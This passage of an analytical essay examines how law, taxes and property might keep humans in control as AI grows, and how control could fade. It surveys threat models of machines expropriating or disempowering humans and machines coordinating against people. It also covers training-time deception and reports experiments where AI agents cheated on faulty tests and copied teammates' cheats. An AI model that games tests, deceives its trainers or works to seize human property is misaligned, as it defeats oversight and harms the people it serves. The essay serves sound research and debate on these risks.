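Keeping most of the world's wealth under human control is a much bigger task, and these laws are poorly designed for it. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that software already makes binding contracts for people and companies without being a legal person. A machine could therefore run a company that owns land, hires lawyers and sues its rivals, and Idaho's law would protect that company's personhood. Ohio's bill would ensure that the company had a human director, but she could approve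 every decision the machine made without understanding any of them. People would still own the shares and receive the dividends, so the law would protect their income better than their authority over the company.

Even that protection would last only as long as humans decided who counts as a person. Chesterman thinks states should refuse AI personhood for now, but he also asks whether humanity will "still control the pen" if superintelligence arrives.

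### Jobs and decisions reserved for humans

The law already reserves a lot of work for people. AEI estimates that around a fifth of jobs require formal certification. Other rules require a human to be present, make the final decision, sit at the controls or take responsibility. American freight trains must carry two crew members, for example, while European countries have gone down to one. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence, and corporate officers must certify their companies' regulatory filings.

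Courts have upheld some of these restrictions as applied to new technology. For example, North Carolina requires a land surveying licence to make some drone maps, and a federal court let the state enforce that rule against drone operators.

Rhode Island's rule on staffed checkouts protects cashiers' income but gives them no authority, and shoppers presumably pay for it through higher prices. Insurance rules are meant to protect human authority. AEI reports that seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about coverage or reimbursement. These laws may save few jobs, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery would at least know that a person took part in the decision.

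The value of requiring human approval depends on what the person does. Suppose an insurer's software prepares 480 decisions a day for one doctor to approve. In an eight-hour day, she has one minute for each. A stricter law could require half an hour on each decision, but the insurer would then need 30 doctors.

Even unlimited time wouldn't help if the machine had much better judgement. If it got 99.9% of yes-or-no decisions right, the doctor got 95% right, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree about 5% of the time, and the machine would be right in about 98% of those disagreements. If she overruled it every time they disagreed, she would nearly always replace a right decision with a wrong one. A rule that now catches a clumsy program's errors would then cause errors, and patients might demand its repeal. Some people might still want a human to decide, as they might want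 a human jury, but the law would need a justification other than preventing errors.

### Votes and offices reserved for humans

Legislatures have had little reason to reserve votes and public offices for humans, because no machine has been able to claim them. The people who wrote older laws mostly assumed that voters and officials would be human. The US Constitution, for example, gives citizenship to "persons born or naturalized" in the country and sets minimum ages for members of Congress and the president. The personhood laws reinforce this assumption, since a machine that isn't a person can hardly be a citizen.

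Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. Liebman thinks this was probably a publicity stunt, because the government never released any documents to support the claim.

The case for reserving votes for humans is strongest for minds that their owners can copy. Liebman warns that companies or governments might control billions of artificial voters and skew elections. Even 171 million model copies, Epoch AI's higher estimate for chips shipped through 2027, would outnumber the about 155 million people who voted in the 2024 US presidential election. If each copy had a vote, whoever controlled them could outvote all of those people.

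Reserving votes for humans protects their authority directly and their income indirectly, because voters can choose a government that taxes machines and pays people. It has almost no downside today. If machines became much more capable than politicians, people would lose whatever better leaders could have given them. Emulations that remembered being citizens might also resent losing the vote, and Hanson's warning about excluded groups would apply to them. A human-only ballot also does not stop a machine from advising every minister or persuading half the electorate.

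### Taxes and transfers

Governments now rely heavily on taxing work. *Position* uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how badly this would go if income shifted from workers to the owners of capital. The most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. Take ε to be 0.5. If workers receive 60% of income, the limit is about 46% of GDP. If they receive 5%, it is under 5%, at a time when far more people would need support.

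The paper proposes a token tax as a remedy. Tokens are the pieces of text, such as words or parts of words, that language models read and write, and companies often charge for AI by the token. The government would add a percentage to the price at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, the AI company would owe 10 cents when a customer used $1 worth of tokens. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that bought AI to serve other businesses would pay nothing.

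Each country would collect the tax where people used the AI, so even a country with no AI companies could raise money from it. To stop sellers from under-reporting, the cloud company that ran the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the number from outside the model, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, it would audit the model with access to its inner workings. The paper leaves the problem of people running models on their own hardware for further research.

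*Position* judges the token tax easier to audit than a levy on automation and less harmful to innovation than a tax on raw computation, but calls for economic modelling of the effects. Falling prices could also reduce revenue. If prices keep dropping about thirteenfold a year, a 10% tax would raise the same amount each year only if people bought thirteen times as much AI of the same quality as the year before.

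The tax is also meant for a fairly early stage of automation, when humans are still the main consumers. The paper doesn't cover a later economy in which AGI both produces and consumes most things, because only the most extreme forecasts include it. In that economy, much of the trade might be between machine-run businesses, and the exemption for business purchases would leave it untaxed. The paper recommends passing the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a later government could still repeal the tax or keep the revenue.

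A one-time transfer of property might be harder to reverse than an annual payment. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill for a national wealth fund that, according to Cappelletti, would be financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If such a fund held voting shares, it could protect a little human authority as well as income, depending on who ran it.

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more radical version, which came to be known as "Inheritance Day". Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, revive the idea for a world in which human skills have little or no economic value. On a chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space, which they could keep, trade or leave to their children. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so each person's share would include about a dozen.

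Peterson and colleagues see several advantages over ordinary redistribution. Nobody would have to give up property they already owned. The handout would happen only once, so it wouldn't reward people for having more children. It would also avoid a wasteful race to claim resources by occupying them. Since most people have no experience managing capital, let alone asteroids, a trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually.

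The plan would probably need a new treaty, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space. People would also need buyers soon, because a star that no spacecraft will reach for centuries would give them nothing to live on in the meantime. Machines expanding into space might pay well for the titles if they respected them, and even a small early payment could make a person rich by today's standards.

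If the machines didn't respect the titles, their human owners could do little about it from Earth. Drexler made his proposal conditional on "active shields", automated defences that would protect people from aggression and theft. The owners would then rely on one set of machines to protect them from another.

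## Would machine minds respect human property and law?

Owning land, shares or distant stars would protect people only if machines respected their property rights. Several writers think powerful machines would do so out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about people.

### Humans as retirees

In 2009, Hanson compared choosing future machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree no longer has skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and a government that keeps thieves away. She doesn't much care how the locals would answer a survey about their values. Hanson thought people should judge machines the same way and worry more about whether they obeyed the law than about whether they shared human values. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his reasoning, people would need to care less about what machines wanted if the machines could best get it through mutually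 agreeable exchanges.

Hanson's plan offers people survival and comfort, but it doesn't keep humans in charge. They would be like a foreign couple who retire to Spain and may live very well there but don't govern the country.

It also needs a reason why the stronger party would leave the savings alone. Hanson asked in 1994 why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. He answered that they know blond people might be next week's victims, and nobody could say where the killing would end. Similarly, young workers don't band together and rob the old, although they could.

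The comparison with old people is imperfect because young workers expect to grow old, while machines don't expect to become human. Hanson admitted this in *The Age of Em*, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in a 2016 Econlib review. Hanson replied that retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans. Working emulations might therefore hesitate to rob humans, especially if both groups relied on the same courts and banks.

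Caplan objected that emulations would think so fast that they would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. At that rate, people would have about an 8% chance of keeping their property for five years. The calculation assumes that every generation faces the same odds, but a custom that had already lasted a hundred generations might be safer than a new one. Even so, a legal system that lasted a thousand emulation years could collapse within months of human time.

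### Why robbery might not pay

Guive Assadi builds a fuller argument on the fear of being next in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. Once AIs have fairly stable goals, he would let them earn wages, make contracts and own property, so that they would lose something if the legal system collapsed.

Alaska's non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main thing stopping them is the damage to everybody's trust in property. Owners elsewhere would wonder whether they were next, and somebody who expects to lose her restaurant soon may not bother to clean its floors.

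His main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. He said in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain all of the decline.

Assadi thinks large societies adopted strong property rights because they needed them to coordinate, and he expects societies of machines to need them too. He doesn't think respect for property comes from human instinct, since hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, which might serve it better than a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for similar rights, but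 Assadi says their proposal assumes machines will still want to buy human labour. His own proposal would work even if people lived entirely on rent and dividends.

The temptation to rob humans would depend partly on how much they owned. Suppose machines own 99% of the world's wealth and humans own 1%. Taking the human share would make the machines about 1% richer. If they cared only about their expected wealth, they would take it only if doing so added less than one percentage point to their risk of losing everything. If humans owned half, the machines could double their wealth and would accept up to 50 percentage points of extra risk. Humans would therefore become safer from robbery as their share shrank, and the most dangerous time would be early on, when they still owned nearly everything. A small faction of machines that kept everything it took would be more tempted than these figures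 suggest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of building superhuman AI, argue against the idea that humans could go on owning nearly everything. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Nobody could predict when the residents would revolt or what government would follow, but the mice would clearly end up with little or no power. This is a persuasive objection to permanent human rule over much more capable machines, but a weaker objection to humans keeping a small share of property, because people, unlike mice, can understand a contract and complain when somebody breaks it.

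### One machine that needs nobody

Assadi's argument works only if machines would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, property rights only for machines with superhuman coordination, and property rights for all AIs but no humans.

Assadi concedes that a single superintelligence that could kill everyone and run the economy alone would have no practical reason not to steal everything, because it would have no trading partners to frighten. Such a system might emerge if AI systems rapidly improved their own software. In the model he uses, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement helps AI researchers make the next one sooner, and fizzles out if r is below 1.

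Assadi thought there was about an even chance that r for AI had recently been above 1. But developers had been adding chips and data throughout, and a rapid software explosion would leave no time to do that. In January 2026 he put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. He called the estimates of r extremely noisy, so his figure is mostly a judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether a single AI would come to dominate. They add that one machine could end up ruling even without a sudden intelligence explosion, because several rival AIs might prefer to build a joint successor that pursued a combination of their goals rather than keep competing.

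### Machines that trust each other without courts

Separate machines could also manage without human property law if they had better ways to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make inspection easier. People couldn't join deals that relied on these methods because they couldn't tell a trustworthy mind design from a fraudulent one.

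Assadi expects machines to coordinate better than people but doubts that their trust problems would disappear. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one might hide a back door in it.

He also argues that big differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft. Amazon uses software and corporate structures that a beach ice cream seller may never understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. Machines could similarly make complicated deals among themselves and still respect the simpler kinds of property that people understand. But this example leaves out that a state stronger than Amazon protects the seller with police and could imprison Amazon's managers for robbing him. If machines were stronger than every human government, other machines would have to protect him.

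The way people treat animals is a less comforting comparison. Assadi says people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, replied that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, yet people kill pigs without worrying that AIs might follow their example. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone else's right to life, and that most people have never thought about how stronger minds might treat them, whereas machines would know that stronger machines were coming.

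### Copies that share one purpose

Copies of the same emulation might trust each other especially easily. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An organisation could test copies of one emulation in staged situations until it was sure of their loyalties, then save that version and copy it as needed. After a short period of work, it would replace each copy with a fresh one before the old one's values could change. Billions of copies with the same motives could staff an army or a bureaucracy and cooperate without needing law.

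Most people would object to being deleted after work. But some might see it as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking, and Shulman thinks the market would favour such people. An employer could save a worker's mind at its most alert and use a fresh copy for every short task, which might increase productivity several times over.

Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would hate that outcome, but a superorganism could accept it because it would replace its dead members as soon as it had built new hardware with the spoils.

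Rival superorganisms might also enforce treaties with each other. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could send only short, public messages. The inspectors would regularly revert to saved states so they couldn't carry secrets home. A coalition with such inspections could agree to rob humans while protecting its members from one another, so its members would be much less afraid of being robbed next.

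Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that maintaining shared values takes a lot of resources. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and extreme loyalty might reduce mental agility somewhat. Hanson thought property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains with fewer resources. Superorganisms would still need property law to stop other emulations from robbing or enslaving their members. He concluded that emulations would, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than people do.

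Hanson is probably right that emulations wouldn't merge into one worldwide organisation, but human property could be in danger long before that. In a 1994 essay, he himself wrote that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. A few dozen fairly united families of copies could then decide whether to rob humanity, and they would agree much more easily than billions of strangers would.

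### Property for machines only

AIs could also keep property rights among themselves and cancel them for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't think he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Machines might likewise keep doing business with an AI that took things from people.

Assadi thinks machines are unlikely to draw the line between themselves and people if many kinds of AI have worked alongside people for years, because the natural alliances would include both. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, or if people keep AIs as slaves, which would give the AIs an obvious common enemy.

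Filan suggested that machines could draw a less arbitrary line, protecting everyone who still did useful work and taking the property of everyone who didn't. Assadi replied that newer machines would eventually make today's useful ones obsolete, and that anyone planning to retire would want a rule that protected retired people's savings.

Filan then imagined some machines that could never become obsolete and did 60% of the work, while weaker machines did the other 40%. Assadi thought that if the strongest machines robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the strongest could seize the weaker machines' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the victims might destroy the computers first, and that small models might still be the most efficient choice for simple jobs. Filan's objection seems stronger than these replies,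 because machines could copy themselves onto captured computers almost immediately.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI takes some human property and others then have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 independent AIs had a 0.5% chance of taking property, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought other AIs might police the offenders to protect the system.

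He put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5–10% even if society followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if it didn't. He expects AIs to control most property either way. His proposal, like Hanson's, is a way for people to keep their lives and savings, but machines would still end up with most of the power.

### Losing everything lawfully

Machines that gained from trading with people might still want to eliminate them. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the usual argument from comparative advantage assumes machines could not eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. People do something similar when they clear a forest and all the animals in it to build houses.

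Machines could also ruin people without stealing anything, by selling them addictive substances or tricking them into a series of bad trades that were each legal. The forum post *on owning galaxies* likewise argues that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away all their property. The owners would have consented, but they would be as poor as if their property had been expropriated.

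The law could offer some protection. Courts sometimes cancel contracts when one side has exploited the other, and a trust can stop people from selling the capital they live on. But these protections would fail if machines could also persuade the judges and trustees.

### Law or design?

Everyone who relies on self-interest to make machines respect property and law assumes that machines will have wishes that might conflict with people's. People might instead build or choose machines that have no desire to rob anyone.

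In his review, Caplan asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. He thought that if emulations ever existed, people would select them so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat. He meant his 40% figure to show where Hanson's assumptions led, but he rejected those assumptions. He also thought humans, as the owners, would be "ultimately in charge". Hanson replied in the comments that control isn't always so easy, and asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

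Docile emulations would also protect whoever gave them orders, and that person might not want to protect everyone else. A perfectly obedient employee will help her boss break the law. Shulman noticed the same problem with superorganisms, groups of identical, loyal copies that could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the law would need trustworthy machines to enforce it. They added that a safe design could lead to a good outcome even if machines gained power within a few years, whereas gradually bringing machines into human institutions would work only if the machines gained power slowly. Testing would be hard in either case, since a machine with the wrong goals might pretend to behave well throughout its training.

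Assadi accepts that giving machines property rights would do little for human safety if people could guarantee that machines would always do what people wanted. But he expects later machines to drift away from the values of the first ones, so he wants a legal system that those later machines already depend on. The best reason to care about law as well as design is that designers would have to succeed with every new generation, and the law might limit the damage when they failed. The law could do much less about a failure in the first machines powerful enough to ignore it.

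The way machines are trained might also preserve existing law, even if nobody planned it. A commenter on *on owning galaxies* noted that companies train their models to follow a written specification, and expected future specifications to keep requiring models to obey national law. If superintelligent machines followed such a document as its writers intended, money and property might survive because nobody had time to replace them. Another commenter objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their rules.

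### Do today's machines follow rules?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of cheating, with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, and in another, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

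Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents often worked better. When agents saw one teammate's cheat, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated even after a warning.

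The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its training may partly explain this, which would support the view that design matters. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The agents readily copied one another, which makes Filan's chain reaction more plausible. But the experiments didn't test anything close to robbery. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also had no wages or property, so the results can't show whether a stake in the legal system would have kept them honest. A closer test would give agents savings they could lose, then let them watch a teammate rob somebody weaker.

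## How could human control fade while the laws stay in force?

Machines could end up running society without breaking any law, through gradual disempowerment. Companies, officials and voters might hand over one task after another, each for a sensible reason, and nobody would have to repeal the laws that put humans in charge.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues base the theory on the claim that, although constitutions and elections help, institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they couldn't run without people.

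### What institutions need from people

Workers who are hard to replace can influence a company by striking, quitting or refusing an order they think is wrong. If machines replace them, they lose this influence as well as their wages. People also lose influence when machines take over buying, lending and investing. A supermarket's software might order food from a farm's software, and together the two programs might determine what a whole region grows.

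*Who's in Charge?* suggests that human control could start to fade before machines work alone, when people with AI assistants compete against people without them. For example, a newspaper with AI assistants might publish ten times as many stories as its rival, but the stories might reflect its journalists' values less well. If it drove the rival out of business, readers would get news that neither paper's journalists would have chosen to write.

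Culture has also depended on people. Until recently, a song or a political idea survived only if people kept repeating it. Machines can now write, argue and keep people company. Jedlička's summary of the theory, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that a flood of machine-made content would change how culture evolves and might exploit human weaknesses. Some of it might persuade people to give up control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, report growing support for the idea that AI should succeed humanity. But machine-made content is cheap, so people who wanted humans to stay in charge could also produce plenty of it.

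Governments need taxpayers, clerks, police and soldiers, and those people sometimes refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Machine soldiers would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed them to.

Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep influence in the others. A woman who loses her savings today can usually go back to work. If nobody needed her work, she would depend on the government to protect her property or pay her a pension, just when the government had less need of her. Machine-run businesses could also pay for lobbying and for media that made human control look old-fashioned. Voters who believed those media would be less likely to support taxing the businesses.

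But the same connections could also protect people. Humans start with nearly all the wealth and every vote, so they could tax machines and pay for media they trust. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to explain why power would keep moving to machines, and their main explanation is competition. A company that waits a week for a human committee may lose to one that decides in a second, and a country could lose a war for the same reason. How quickly humans lost control would depend largely on how strong this competition was and whether governments could agree to limit it.

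### States that live on oil

*Position* compares oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, to a future state funded by AI taxes. These countries provide a partial test of the theory.

Kuwait is an example of citizens keeping their income while losing political power. Oil pays for their public-sector salaries, health care and subsidies. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but the salaries continued.

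Norway is the best-known exception. When oil companies made the first big discovery there in 1969, the country already had an established democracy, a competent civil service and citizens who were used to paying taxes. It has since built a public fund worth about $2 trillion. Botswana has held regular elections since the 1960s while living largely on diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. These countries suggest that good institutions can survive easy money if they are in place before it arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

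But Norway's government still depends on its citizens. Most adults there work and pay taxes, and Norwegians staff the ministries, the police and the army. Even the Gulf monarchs need their subjects not to revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on things such as housing and salaries. A ruler with machine police would have less reason to spend like this, so the example of oil states probably makes full automation look safer than it would be.

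### Machines inside the law

Governments also need people to write, interpret and enforce laws, and machines have started to do some of this work. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how AI agents could move from being subject to the law to producing it.

Kolt's example is a start-up whose founder instructs several AI agents and then leaves them alone. One agent collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. It isn't a legal person, but its behaviour either complies with the law or breaks it, so Kolt calls it a subject of law in practice. It becomes a user of law when it makes a contract to buy non-public data. If the seller didn't deliver, the agent might try to sue, though for now it would need a human to go to court for it.

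Machines also draft laws. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only afterwards. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws and that some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. Machines could also help enforce laws, starting with jobs such as spotting tax evasion or issuing traffic fines. If officials gave the machines more discretion, the machines would decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

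Councillors still voted on the ordinance in Porto Alegre, and judges still sign their opinions. But machines may gain influence over the rules that apply to machines. An AI system that drafted cryptocurrency rules, for example, could make them lenient for AI systems that trade online. People might give AI systems this influence without any scheming by the systems. Anthropic, for instance, lists several Claude models as authors on the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

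Another problem is that many legal systems might rely on the same few models. Courts can catch a legislature's mistakes partly because different people work in them. If a statute's drafter and the judge who interprets it consult the same model, they will tend to miss the same things. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies had 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

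The law could also become too difficult for people to use, a danger Kolt calls "legal disempowerment". Kolt imagines rules that change faster than anyone can read them, judgments that no human can follow, and safety standards that only a machine can meet. A builder might have to guard against ten million separate risks. She would still have all the legal rights she has today, but she would need a machine to tell her what they were.

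Machine enforcement could make such laws harder to change. If machines detected every minor offence, civil disobedience would become very difficult, and people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before a court heard their case.

Kolt doubts that threats of punishment would control machines, since their motives may be unfamiliar and people may be unable to switch off the most capable ones. He is more hopeful about designing machines to treat the law as a duty and respect its purpose even when nobody is watching. But this approach becomes circular once machines help write the law they are supposed to follow. Kolt points out that corporations already influence the rules that govern them, and that the law has had mixed success in controlling them. Machines would probably be harder to control, because corporations still need human managers and workers, whom courts can send to prison.

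### How an approval becomes a signature

Suppose a country passes a law that nobody may lose a welfare benefit until a human officer has approved the decision. The benefits office has 20 officers and handles 400 cases a day, so each officer can spend 24 minutes on a case in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to read the important documents and sometimes telephone the claimant.

The office then buys a machine that can review every claim each month instead of once every few years. The number of cases rises to 8,000 a day, which leaves each officer 72 seconds per case. Going back to 24 minutes per case would take 400 officers. The finance ministry won't pay for them, because the machine makes fewer mistakes than the old office did.

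An officer who has 72 seconds for a 300-page file can't read it, so she reads the machine's summary. If the machine has misread a bank statement, the summary repeats the mistake. To reject a recommendation, she must write down her reasons, which takes half an hour and puts her 25 cases behind. After ten years, most of the officers who learned to assess claims by hand have retired, and their replacements have never done it.

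If the machine is wrong in one case in 200, it makes 40 mistakes a day. If the officers catch one mistake in 20, they stop two, and the other 38 decisions go out with a valid human signature. Every officer has obeyed the law, and a court that checked only for a signature would find nothing wrong. Claimants may be better off, because the machine is more accurate than the old office. Control could fade without much protest partly because people can get better decisions while losing the ability to make or correct them.

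Human approval can fail even when people don't have thousands of cases to review. Chin and colleagues describe a promotion that Starbucks Korea launched in May 2026 for a tumbler it called a "tank". The company held "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan when someone asked for a rhyme. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never went through approval.

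Customers were furious, many boycotted the company, and the chief executive lost his job. People eventually corrected the mistake, but only because the public could see the slogan and understood what it meant. A mistake deep in one person's benefits file would attract much less attention.

There is also some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on machines. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then had to continue without it. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. The experiments don't show the effects on professionals over many years, but a benefits officer who had never assessed a claim by hand would presumably do worse than someone who had lost an AI assistant that day.

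A better law could limit each officer's caseload, require her to read the file before seeing the machine's recommendation, and give her as much time to reject it as to accept it. Chin and colleagues also suggest that organisations give AI systems responsibility gradually and "demote" them when they perform badly. These measures would help, but they would cost money, and an office competing with faster ones would be tempted to drop them.

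### Owners who can't supervise their agents

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that shareholders already have little control over the companies they own. Managers know far more about the business and spend all day on it, while an investor with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them. In practice, most shareholders can only stop the worst abuses.

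The gap would be much wider if the managers were machines that thought faster than their owners, coordinated easily with one another and worked in industries that hadn't existed a year earlier. Suppose such a company's machines proposed spending $50 billion on a new kind of factory. The shareholders could vote against it, but they would rely on the machines' forecasts to decide. They might still receive excellent dividends. Millidge thinks humans could pass the point of no return while still owning most of the economy.

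He also doubts that they would keep owning most of it, even if they spent nothing. To capture all the gains from growth, human owners would have to charge every machine business the most it was willing to pay for capital. They would need to know what each business could earn, and in new industries the businesses would know far more about that than the owners. If machines could own property and kept just 1% of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share would fall to half after 69 rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

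Millidge's remedy is to stop people from creating populations of machines that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Only humans would pursue long-term goals of their own, and machines would carry out limited tasks. He thinks the economic pressure to build fully independent machines is fairly weak. A commenter on the essay replied that an employee who can work towards long-term goals is worth more than one who can't, and expected companies to want the same from machines. That seems right, but a company would still want the machine to work towards the company's goals. The commenter also made this point, arguing that machines could be good at long-term work and still be controllable.

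Another commenter thought supervision would stop being a problem if engineers learned to make machines fully loyal without making them less competitive. If humans owned 90% of the capital, 90% of the machine managers and workers would then be devoted to making their human owners richer and more powerful. This is the best answer to Millidge, though engineers don't yet know how to make such machines. It also protects the owners' wealth better than their authority. An owner who can't understand her choices can tell a loyal manager to make her rich and not hurt anyone, but the manager will have to decide almost everything else.

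### Resistance and better advice

Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment describe a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, and that they leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Fear of AI could even cause upheaval before the machines are capable of much, just as a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

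The bills to ban superintelligence are an early sign of such resistance. The prospect of resistance is a good objection to the idea that humans will drift into powerlessness without noticing, but resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike would achieve little in a country whose machines did all the work. People who wanted to resist would therefore need to start early, perhaps before most of them had suffered any harm.

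Machines might also strengthen voters. Few people today can read a 1,000-page bill, but a personal AI adviser could read it in seconds, explain how it would affect their rent and draft a letter to their representative. If everybody had a loyal and capable adviser, democracy might work better than it does now. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about companies that AI would run for human owners, Arbel and colleagues also look to voters for protection. Voters could, for example, ban AI from critical sectors or let an AI-run company grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

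An adviser would be less useful if the other side had much better ones. If a voter had one assistant and a ministry had ten thousand more capable ones, her assistant might honestly conclude that the ministry was right about everything. If the ministry's machines served it as an institution, the minister might end up approving whatever they proposed. If they instead obeyed the president personally, the president could ignore the minister, the civil service and eventually the voters. It would be safer if they also answered to the courts and parliament, though judges and legislators would need advisers they could trust.

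Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could control what they care about without controlling AI. A town that kept its own farms, wells and skilled workers could reliably feed itself even if it had no influence over the machines elsewhere. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

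This advice is useful for keeping people alive and comfortable, but it doesn't preserve human primacy. Chin and colleagues don't count an outcome as controlled if it would happen whatever people did, so by their definition humanity doesn't control the sunrise. If machines fed everybody regardless of what anybody wanted, people would eat well but wouldn't control their food supply. People in the self-sufficient town would control their food supply but might have no say in their country's laws.

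### What would show that control is fading?

Auditors could test whether officers still control decisions at the benefits office by slipping 100 files with known errors into its caseload each year. If officers caught 60 of them in the first year and 5 in the tenth, human approval would have become a formality. The office could also switch off the machine for a week and see whether the officers could still do the work. These tests would be better than counting the decisions that machines make, because people may delegate a task and keep the power to take it back. They would also be better than measuring how often officers approve the machine's decisions, since the rate should be high if the machine is accurate.

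Researchers could check whether national governments still did what most voters wanted when machine-run businesses wanted something else. It would be a bad sign if parties that promised to restrict machines repeatedly won office and nothing changed. The test would be most informative in countries where governments had come to rely on taxes from machines. If those governments remained as responsive to voters as other governments, the oil-state comparison would look much weaker.

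*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people can't get their influence back, so it also matters whether they can reverse a handover to AI that goes wrong. The payments company Klarna drastically slowed its hiring of customer service staff after reporting that an AI system did the work of 700 agents. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire people. Klarna could change course because its managers noticed the problem, had the authority to fix it and could still find people who knew how to do the job. If companies and governments could no longer do the same after an obvious failure, the loss of human control would be well advanced.

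## Can laws that hold machines back be enforced?

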